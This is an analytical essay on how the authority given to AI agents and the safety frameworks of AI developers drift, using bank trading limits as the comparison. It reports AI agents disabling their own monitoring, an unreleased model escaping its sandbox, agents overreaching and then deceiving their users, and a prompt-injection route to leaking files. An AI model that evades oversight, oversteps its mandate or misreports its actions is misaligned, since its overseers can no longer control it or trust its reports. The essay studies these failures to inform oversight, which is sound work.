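Claude Code can present a plan for the user to approve before it starts a task. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are presumably easier to judge because they come less often, describe the whole task and use ordinary language. A single command can be harmless or disastrous depending on details the user may not check.

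However, people may reject a plan for reasons other than danger, such as preferring a different design or having forgotten to mention something. The 39% shows that they engage with plans, but it would take an experiment like the one with the testers to show whether they notice dangerous ones.

There is also reason to doubt how independently people judge what an agent proposes. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports a randomized trial in which 50 professionals analyzed data with an AI agent. Several decisions each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favored. On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

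Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. More troubling, participants often seemed unaware of its influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. If people review plans in the same way, they may still give formal approval while the agent makes most of the actual choice.

### Other coding agents

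Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has moved in the same direction. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a classifier that examines actions in context and is now the default for Cursor's new users. Like Anthropic, they argue that people stop reading approval prompts after seeing too many.

Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. Before the change, some of Cursor's business customers had seen about 40% of actions blocked. Fewer interruptions are welcome if the earlier blocks were unnecessary, but these figures do not measure how many dangerous actions now get through. Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 examples from its own staff's work, along with invented cases of rarer dangers, but Gomes and McPeak report no comparison with human reviewers.

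OpenAI's coding agent Codex also has an automatic review mode. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex in this mode, compared with 19.03% when it had full access without review. The review seems to have made a large difference there. OpenAI released a newer version shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### Agents that can spend money

Personal agents that shop for their users still need approval for each purchase. Meta launched one such agent, Muse, in September 2026, and by early November it had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada (Ingham, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, 2026). In October, *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Muse would soon place orders at online stores that use Shopify, as well as search for products. When Muse launched in Britain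 in November, users still had to approve each purchase separately, even if they had connected a store and saved a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

So Muse gained more places to shop while the limit on payment stayed the same. But an agent can make commitments for its user without spending money. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes how Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard in Toronto, had given Muse standing permission to answer messages from buyers. Muse arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard while Robb was away, and the buyer waited about 20 minutes without getting it. Robb had expected Muse to ask him again before anyone visited. The loss was trivial, but the permission, like a broad allow-rule, covered more than the user had in mind.

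OpenAI has taken a similar approach with its personal agents, called Dots. In November, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment service that requires a security check for every purchase. The user sees the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The agent never receives the real card details. OpenAI began with American subscribers to its Pro plan to learn from limited use.

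These approvals should work better than prompts about shell commands, because purchases come up less often and the user can see what each one costs. But if agents start to make many small purchases, users could come to approve them with a fingerprint as automatically as they would with a click. Neither company appears to have published how often its users reject a purchase, and that figure would be hard to interpret without an experiment in which some of the purchases were wrong.

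According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over completely, without approving each one, within limits on spending, categories or time. If ordinary software enforced those limits, they would be hard blocks, stricter than most of Claude Code's allow-rules. But users would set the limits, and many Claude Code users chose very broad permissions when they could.

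Some merchants have set a limit on agents that users cannot raise. United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform.

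## Do AI developers' own safety limits drift?

Permission settings and merchants' rules govern what an agent may do in a particular place. The companies that build the models also publish limits on themselves, in documents called *frontier safety frameworks*. These limits set how capable a model may become before the company must test it further, protect it better or stop.

A framework consists mainly of *capability thresholds* and the safeguards they trigger. A threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as helping to make a biological weapon or doing the work of an AI researcher. The safeguards can include stronger protection against theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer tests its own models against the thresholds.

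The developer also writes the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, was at least the ninth version, and the fifth in less than five months.

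### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 was the ordinary level until May 2025, and ASL-3 adds stricter security and more protection against misuse. Anthropic keeps a public log of its revisions, and these bear most on autonomous work and internal use:

| Date | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests its models every three months | It tests them every six months | Loosening |
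| October 2024 | Early signs of autonomy trigger ASL-3 safeguards | They trigger more testing, and a new threshold covers AI research | Mostly loosening |
| March 2025 | One threshold for AI research | Two thresholds, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress | Mostly clarification |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | Loosening |
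| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic promises not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | It publishes safety goals and risk reports, but promises to delay a model only under certain conditions, such as a significant lead over competitors | Loosening, with more disclosure |
| 2 April 2026 | The AI research threshold could refer to researchers' productivity or to overall progress | It refers to overall progress | Clarification |
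| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic chooses the outside reviewers of its risk reports | The Trust can request a review and must approve the reviewers | Tightening |

Anthropic changed its testing interval after a very small breach. It had finished a round of tests three days late, and it doubled the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It said the extra days had made the tests better, but a three-day delay justifies adding only a few days. Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests could not show the safety margin the old policy required. None of its models had reached ASL-3 at the time, and it disclosed these shortfalls itself, which the banks seldom did.

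The timing looks worse in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company called the revision minor, and it may have been realistic, since it is very hard to stop a skilled employee who already has access. But eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level.

In April 2026, Anthropic also clarified its threshold for AI to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers had taken this to mean that researchers would become twice as productive, but Anthropic said it had always meant that progress itself would be twice as fast. The difference matters because research also needs computing power. If the pace of progress therefore grows with the square root of productivity, researchers would have to become four times as productive to double it, and a model could double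 productivity long before it doubled the pace of progress.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety goals, regular risk reports and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

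Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold for automating entry-level research. If the model had been above it, Anthropic would have had to show in writing that it had dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals. The company added that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore sensibly published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than the previous one.

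Anthropic (2026) said it was rewriting the policy to keep what had worked, fix the shortcomings of the first two years and make its decisions more transparent. It also argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the world might end up less safe. The old promise was general, but a clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The new policy's appendix promises a delay only under stated conditions, notably when Anthropic believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

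*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, narrowly sides with Anthropic. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep, and that the new reports are valuable even though they rely mostly on self-reporting. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Outsiders have trouble checking the reports. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also found the evidence hard to interpret. Readers therefore can't tell independently how close Anthropic's models are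 to the company's threshold for AI research.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several categories, including autonomy. It could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

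The second version of OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025, loosened the treatment of autonomy in some ways and tightened it in others. OpenAI began to track AI self-improvement as a separate category. A model reaches the "High" threshold in this category if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI loosened its treatment of autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and survive outside the company's control, by moving it to a list of research topics, which trigger no safeguards. OpenAI explained that it wanted to concentrate on risks that were plausible, severe and measurable. It also tightened the framework by extending it to powerful agents used only inside the company.

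OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to announce the change and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. The next day it released two new models, o3 and o4-mini, which it had judged to be below "High" in every category, so it did not need the new clause to release them. GovAI's worry about imitation came late, because two leading developers had already written policies that let them loosen their limits if a rival did.

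### The delays of 2026

Developers have also slowed down without a framework forcing them to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required better alignment and better security for its weights than the company had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was prepared to wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new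 essay*.

The second measure applies to internal use. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step towards preventing *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model builds a better successor without human involvement. He suggested that a future law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's own wait could also get longer.

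The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put both measures into its model of AI progress to estimate how much difference they would make. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though this is probably a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up as progress accelerated, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, these delays rise to about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

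The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote scathingly that Amodei's offer amounted to slowing to 85 km/h. Even over six more generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

Besides its length, the wait has another weakness: Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at capabilities, so it could narrow what the rule covers without changing the number 14. Still, a wait of fixed length is easier to enforce than a threshold that depends on a judgment about what a model can do. Lifland also values the wait because it gives the company practice in holding back a model that is ready to use.

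### A speed limit measured by prediction

The new AI research threshold is hard to measure and getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities that matter most to AI research are becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a much simpler measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

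During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions, and they have tended to go with better reasoning and programming.

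Pachocki expects major new capabilities to appear as the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning, and they would then set the next limit. The plan is attractive because developers would decide, before reaching a limit, what they need to learn to cross it. NASA, by contrast, revised its standard for the shuttle's seals as it found damage.

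Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most obvious is that it leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models, using a score for overall capability:

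| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The figures come from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

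Kaplan argued that a developer could also cheat with almost no downside, by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite. The model could be very capable and still be infinitely far from the limit. An auditor would spot this trick, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

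Even honest developers could get different figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. If two equally good models have a total loss of 12 on the same passage, one that splits it into 12 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, and one that splits it into 16 has a loss of 0.75. Developers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily assemble a shared set of test texts.

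Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The two scientists disagree less than this list implies. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, and asked for other measurements too. Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the danger, but evaluators find them the hardest to measure. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple perplexity limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki named no such judge. Larsen and colleagues also warn that unused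 research would accumulate while the limit was in place, so capabilities could jump when developers lifted it.

### Learning or drift?

Anthropic wrote its first policy when nobody knew what a dangerous model would look like or how to test for one, and it has always said it would revise the policy as it learned. A developer that never revised its thresholds would be ignoring three years of evidence. Some of Anthropic's revisions, such as the separate thresholds for AI research, clearly reflect what it learned.

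Critics can point out that the rules were loosened close to model releases. That timing is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because new models appear so often that almost any revision will fall near one. If a company releases a model every ten weeks, a date chosen at random has a 40% chance of being within two weeks of a release. The May 2025 revision is harder to dismiss as coincidence, because it came close to a one-time event, Anthropic's first use of ASL-3.

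The reasons for each change reveal more. A developer has learned something if it relaxes a rule because new evidence shows less danger than it had feared. Anthropic instead justified dropping its general promise to pause by pointing to what competitors would do and what one company could achieve alone. Meanwhile, its own tests were becoming less able to rule out that its models had reached the threshold. Anthropic's reasons may be good ones, just as Credit Suisse really might have lost Archegos as a client. But they concern the drawbacks of keeping the limit, while the evidence about the danger pointed towards a stricter one.

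By the same standard, the November measures count in Anthropic's favor, because it slowed down out of concern about security and alignment even though this hurt its position in a close race. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he calls the standard it sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". Amodei's own proposals partly address that criticism. He wants the law to require independent testing and evaluators inside each company, and to let the government block a training run, which would take the final decision away from the developer.

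## How far does the comparison between traders and AI agents hold?

The trading losses are a useful warning about AI agents only if authority grows in a similar way in both settings. The argument has four premises:

1. People delegate authority to a trader or an agent whose work they cannot fully check.
2. When the work goes well, they delegate more.
3. They compare each increase with the last one instead of with the original limit.
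4. The worst losses are rare and appear late, so a good record gives little warning of them.

### Testing the premises

Users clearly delegate authority to AI agents, and there is some evidence that they delegate more when agents succeed. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes, so this doesn't prove that success led staff to intervene less. Banks also tend to give more authority to traders who succeed. In *Cross-Asset Limit Allocation of Trading Desks*, Bräuning, Du and Stein (2026) studied 1,114 desks at 16 banks and found that limits tend to follow profits, which they call "winner-picking".

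When a bank raises trading limits in one market, it may cut them in others, and the desks whose limits are cut can object. Bräuning and colleagues found that when competitors closed desks in one market, a bank typically raised its own limits there by about 15% and cut its limits in other markets by about 14%. Most users of agents lack this check, because giving one agent access to a calendar takes nothing away from any other agent.

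The idea that people compare each step with the last fits agents less well than traders. Many Claude Code users went in a single step from approving commands one by one to allowing almost any command. The rise in automatic approval that Anthropic describes as gradual is an average over many users. If another one in a hundred users turned off the prompts each week, the average would rise smoothly even though nobody had widened an agent's authority gradually.

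Whether an agent's mistakes stay hidden, as a trader's losses can, depends on the work. Almost half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering, where a test can expose a mistake within minutes. In law, medicine or finance, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it, and a badly drafted contract can look fine until there is a dispute.

Some failures also appear early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had missed, so they paused access. They restored it in limited form after adding tests and monitoring. Small steps are supposed to catch failures in this way, but a short trial with few users can reveal only fairly common ones.

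### Permissions do not add up like money

Traders' limits have a common unit. If two desks have value at risk of v₁ and v₂, and their results are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the combined figure is

VaR = √(v₁² + v₂² + 2ρv₁v₂).

Two desks with VaRs of $3 million and $4 million have a combined VaR of $5 million if their results are unrelated and $7 million if they move exactly together. Under these assumptions, the combined VaR is never more than the sum of the two, so a manager who adds them won't underestimate it.

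The same shortcut, judging each item separately, can fail badly with permissions. An agent can't leak private files if it can read them but has no way to send anything, or if it can send email but can't read them. An agent with both permissions can send a salary list to the wrong person, and if it also reads web pages, a stranger can plant an instruction on one telling it to do so. Someone who approved each permission separately might have correctly judged each one harmless on its own.

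The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of permissions. With n permissions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 permissions make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Most pairs are harmless, but adding the twentieth permission creates 19 more pairs to check. Anthropic found that few actions seemed irreversible, but it rated each action separately and could not reconstruct how its customers' agents combined them, so the finding does not measure how dangerous the combinations are.

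### Many copies of one model

A bank's traders make different mistakes, at least some of the time. A company that runs 1,000 copies of an agent may get the same mistake 1,000 times. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of a serious error on a given day. The company should expect an average of ten errors a day, whether or not the errors are related. If they are independent, it would see more than 25 in one day less than once in 10,000 days. If all the copies share one weakness and meet the same trigger, all 1,000 would fail together on one day in 100, on average, with no errors on the other days.

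Running many copies of an agent at once also makes its record look longer than it is. If the copies complete a thousand tasks successfully on one quiet morning, the results are evidence only of how the agent behaves in quiet conditions.

Separate firms can also act in the same way at the same time. *Risk-averse Dealers in a Risk-free Market* (Li, Petrasek and Tian, 2025) examines trading in American government bonds in March 2020. Volatility raised VaR at many desks at once, and the average desk came close to its limit. Dealers cut their holdings just as clients were rushing to sell, and the limits helped to make them pull back together. A safety check shared by many agents could similarly make them fail together, by blocking the same legitimate action everywhere or letting the same dangerous one through. There is little public evidence on how often copies of an agent fail together in real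 work, so the size of this problem is uncertain.

Speed makes it worse, because an agent can repeat an error many times before a person has read the first alert.

### Persistence in place of a bonus

Li, Petrasek and Tian explain trading limits partly by how banks pay traders. Traders keep a share of the profits but do not repay large losses, so they have a reason to take too much risk. An AI agent has no bonus or job to protect, so it lacks the motive that led traders at National Australia Bank to hide their losses.

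But training can have a similar effect. A model rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to keep going when it meets an obstacle, including one that someone put there on purpose. OpenAI found that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety tests mostly check whether agents refuse harmful instructions or follow procedures, and proposes a test of whether agents break constraints to reach an assigned goal.

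According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence. An agent can therefore interpret its mandate too broadly even when no one has approved an increase in its authority. A trader can hardly misread a limit of $95 million, but much of an agent's mandate is written in ordinary language, which is easier to misread.

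Training can also lead an agent to ask for guidance, whereas Kerviel and Leeson had every reason to avoid their managers' questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

### Logs, replays and reversals

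Agents are much easier to study than traders. A company can record every action, restore a deleted file from a backup, and run the agent again on the same task. Before widening a mandate, it could replay 500 old tasks with the new permissions in a test environment to see what the agent would have done, which no bank can do with a trader.

If the agent sends a different email during a replay, nobody knows how the recipient would have answered. Logs also help only if someone examines them, and Société Générale already held the records that would have exposed Kerviel. Logs may also be scattered. Anthropic cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, so the customer has to keep the full record.

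An AI agent can also give a dishonest account of its actions without a bonus to motivate it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. Logs should therefore come from the software that carries out the actions, not from the agent's own report.

### Does a new model deserve the old one's record?

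A trader remains the same person from year to year, but a developer can replace the model inside an agent while the agent keeps its name and permissions. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model came out only six weeks after Opus 4.7. An agent that does five tasks a day completes 210 in six weeks. Even if all 210 succeed, its failure rate could still be about 1.4% by the earlier clean-record calculation, and the count starts again when a new model replaces the old one.

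Users will naturally want to carry the old record over. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how far that is justified. Suppose the old version's failure rate is known to be p, and an assessor is confident with probability c that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, a new version that is worse fails every time. Before any testing, the expected failure rate is then at most

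c × p + (1 − c) × 1.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Bound if the old one failed once in 1,000 tasks | Bound if the old one failed once in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Making the old version's record 100 times better hardly changes the first two rows, because nearly all of the bound comes from doubt about the new version. The bound is very pessimistic, and a few successful tests would rule out a model that always fails. But it shows that testing the new version is more useful than extending the old version's record.

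Littlewood and colleagues also found that treating a new version as if it had the old version's odds makes later predictions too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly better. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one task in 100, and an update cuts the failure rate in the second case to one in 500. After the new version completes 500 tasks without failing, its expected failure rate is about one in 1,900, but someone using the old odds would calculate one in 15,000. This is because 500 clean tasks almost rule out a fault that occurs once in 100 tasks, while a rarer fault could easily not have appeared yet.

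Discarding the old record would also be wasteful. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much partial credit a self-driving car could keep when it moved from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from winter counted for about as much as 120 from summer. That ratio depends on their assumptions, and the car's software stayed the same, so it can't be applied directly to AI models.

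A new model can also match its predecessor overall but be worse at the task a particular user needs. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 4.6 showed about as little misaligned behavior as its predecessor, but more "overly agentic behavior" when operating a computer. Anthropic did not consider the increase serious enough to affect the release. A user who had let the previous model operate a computer unsupervised would still have had reason to check the new one.

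An agent's track record can stop applying even if its model stays the same. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that evidence of reliability applies to a whole configuration, including the model's weights, system prompt, filters and request routing. For example, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cybersecurity tests when safeguards were off, but comparable when they were on.

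### How often do raised limits end badly?

MF Global, Lehman and the others are well documented because they failed. They show how a raised limit can lead to disaster, but not how often it does. Finding that out would require following the many ordinary increases.

From 2016 to 2023, the banks in Bräuning and colleagues' data raised a desk's VaR limit in 7.9% of months, cut it in 8.0% and left it unchanged in 84.1%. They made about 3,000 increases, or roughly one per desk per year. Li, Petrasek and Tian found a similar pattern at 18 desks trading government bonds, where the daily chance of an increase was 0.29% and the daily chance of a cut was 0.24%. In March 2020 the daily chance of an increase rose to 3%. *Internal Risk Limits of Dealers and Corporate Bond Market Making* (2022) found that corporate bond dealers also eased their limits that month, but by less than their exposure grew.

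Trading desks normally lower limits as well as raise them. MF Global's board was unusual because it kept approving increases and never carried out a cut. The steady spread of very broad allow-rules in Claude Code looks more like MF Global's pattern than an ordinary trading desk's, but Anthropic did not report how many users deleted such rules.

These figures do not give a failure rate, because neither study reports what desks lost after an increase. Even if none of the 3,000 increases had ended in disaster, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Comparing desks with and without increases would also be misleading, because banks favor desks that are already doing well. The median desk uses only about a quarter of its limit, so many increases probably changed nothing. And American rules require banks to document the reasons for an increase and have it independently reviewed, whereas a programmer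 can save an allow-rule with one keystroke.

The catalogue of 44 agent incidents has the same gap, since nobody knows how many similar agents behaved well.

### What tight limits cost

Refusing to widen a mandate does harm, though the harm rarely leads to an inquiry. Li, Petrasek and Tian found that in the 2020 crisis, a desk that was using twice as much of its limit bought about 15% less from clients who needed to sell. *The effects of the Volcker rule on corporate bond trading* examined an American law that restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Customers of the affected banks paid 0.20 to 0.45 percentage points more, or $2,000 to $4,500 on a $1 million trade, and there was no sign that the banks' bond trading had become less risky. Some customers moved to dealers the law didn't cover. Users of AI agents avoid controls in much the same way when they switch off permission prompts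 they find tiresome.

Anthropic thinks agents could handle more autonomy than they get. As evidence, it compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours with the longest turns in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how long a person would need and the second how long the agent runs. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent alone with a live database, though it may be a very good reason to let one work overnight on a draft that its user can discard.

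## What rules should govern an AI agent's growing mandate?

An agent needs few limits when it is working on a draft that its user can discard, but if it can spend money or delete records, its mandate should grow only for good reason. The trading losses suggest seven rules for this. They are proposals, not established practice, and each has a drawback.

### Compare every increase with the original mandate

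MF Global's directors compared each request with the limit they had just raised. In September 2010, they could have agreed to hold a full review before letting the limit rise more than 50% above the original $4 billion, and to decide from scratch in that review how much of this risk to take.

According to the U.S. House staff's figures, the rise was only 45% in early March 2011. The extension of 23 March, which included a separate $1 billion for Belgium, brought it to 70%, so the review would have come in late March, seven months before the bankruptcy.

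This is only an illustration, and a review can still end in approval. The directors already knew about most of the warning signs and kept voting yes. The 50% threshold was also chosen in hindsight. A threshold of 40% would have moved the review to early March, and one of 75% to June. The baseline matters even more, because the request for $4 billion was itself a 300% increase over the $1 billion limit of summer 2010. The baseline should therefore be the limit in force before the growth began.

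A successful review should not reset the count either. If it did, four reviews could let a limit grow fivefold, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a firmer safeguard, a ceiling that the user fixes when granting authority and that no record of good performance can raise. If B is everything the user might allow and P is what the agent requests, then

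active authority = P ∩ B,

which means whatever appears in both. Suppose B lets an agent read the stock list and buy supplies for up to $400. If the agent asks to spend $150 and to email suppliers, it can get the $150 but not the email. Only the user can add email, by making a new grant.

Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed its ceiling if separate software, out of the agent's reach, checks every consequential action and never underestimates what the action will do. The proof also requires any helper agents to stay within a ceiling that the user has set. It does not cover dangerous combinations of permitted actions, such as reading a salary list and sending email.

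Percentages do not work for a list of permissions, so a company could show the original list beside the current one at every request and require a full review after, say, three additions or the first irreversible one. Any such count is crude, and if reviews come too often, people will sign them off as routinely as NASA's staff signed waivers.

### Let temporary increases lapse by themselves

Credit Suisse extended its temporary limit for Archegos the morning after staff asked. Software can instead make a temporary limit expire unless somebody acts to extend it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a design in which an agent starts with little authority and leases more when a task requires it. The extra authority ends when the lease expires, the agent gives it back or a budget runs out. If the agent has a lasting need for more,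 its owner can raise the baseline in a separate decision.

Such designs are rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found ways to grant and check permission but almost none to withdraw it or let it expire. *CreepScope* (2026) uses the term "privilege creep" for authority that an agent keeps after last using it, which an attacker who takes over a later step can still exploit. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 44 of 695 items as cases where authority outlasted its original conditions, although the users had granted nothing further.

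Even when a product makes some approvals expire, they may be the wrong ones. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes the settings of Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a shell command can be permanent for a project, even though shell commands can do more damage. CodeBuddy does ask again if a command looks suspicious.

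A lease can run out halfway through a task, and users annoyed by this will choose long leases or renew them without thinking. Renewals should therefore count toward the cumulative test. The end of a lease also doesn't undo commitments made under it. MF Global's bonds outlasted its temporary limit, and an agent with two weeks' permission to buy an annual subscription can commit its user for a year. A temporary permission should cover only commitments that end before it does.

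### Treat a changed measure as a changed limit

JPMorgan's new model halved the measured risk, so the same limit allowed traders to take twice as much risk as before. Adjusting a limit for a change in measurement is simple with a spending cap. Suppose an office caps purchases at $100 including tax and delivery, and now wants to count only the price of the item. If item prices have averaged 80% of the total, the new cap should be $80. Keeping the cap at $100 would amount to a 25% increase, and anyone who wants that can ask for it.

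Permissions have no such conversion, and a change is easier to miss. After an update, a calendar tool might start emailing everyone invited to a meeting, even though the rule allowing the tool hasn't changed. Replaying past actions would show how many the old settings would have blocked but the new ones would allow.

It makes sense to test a change to a tool only if it affects what the tool can send, spend, alter or delete. Tools change constantly, and most changes are harmless, so testing all of them would waste a lot of time.

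### Attach a deadline and a default reduction to every breach

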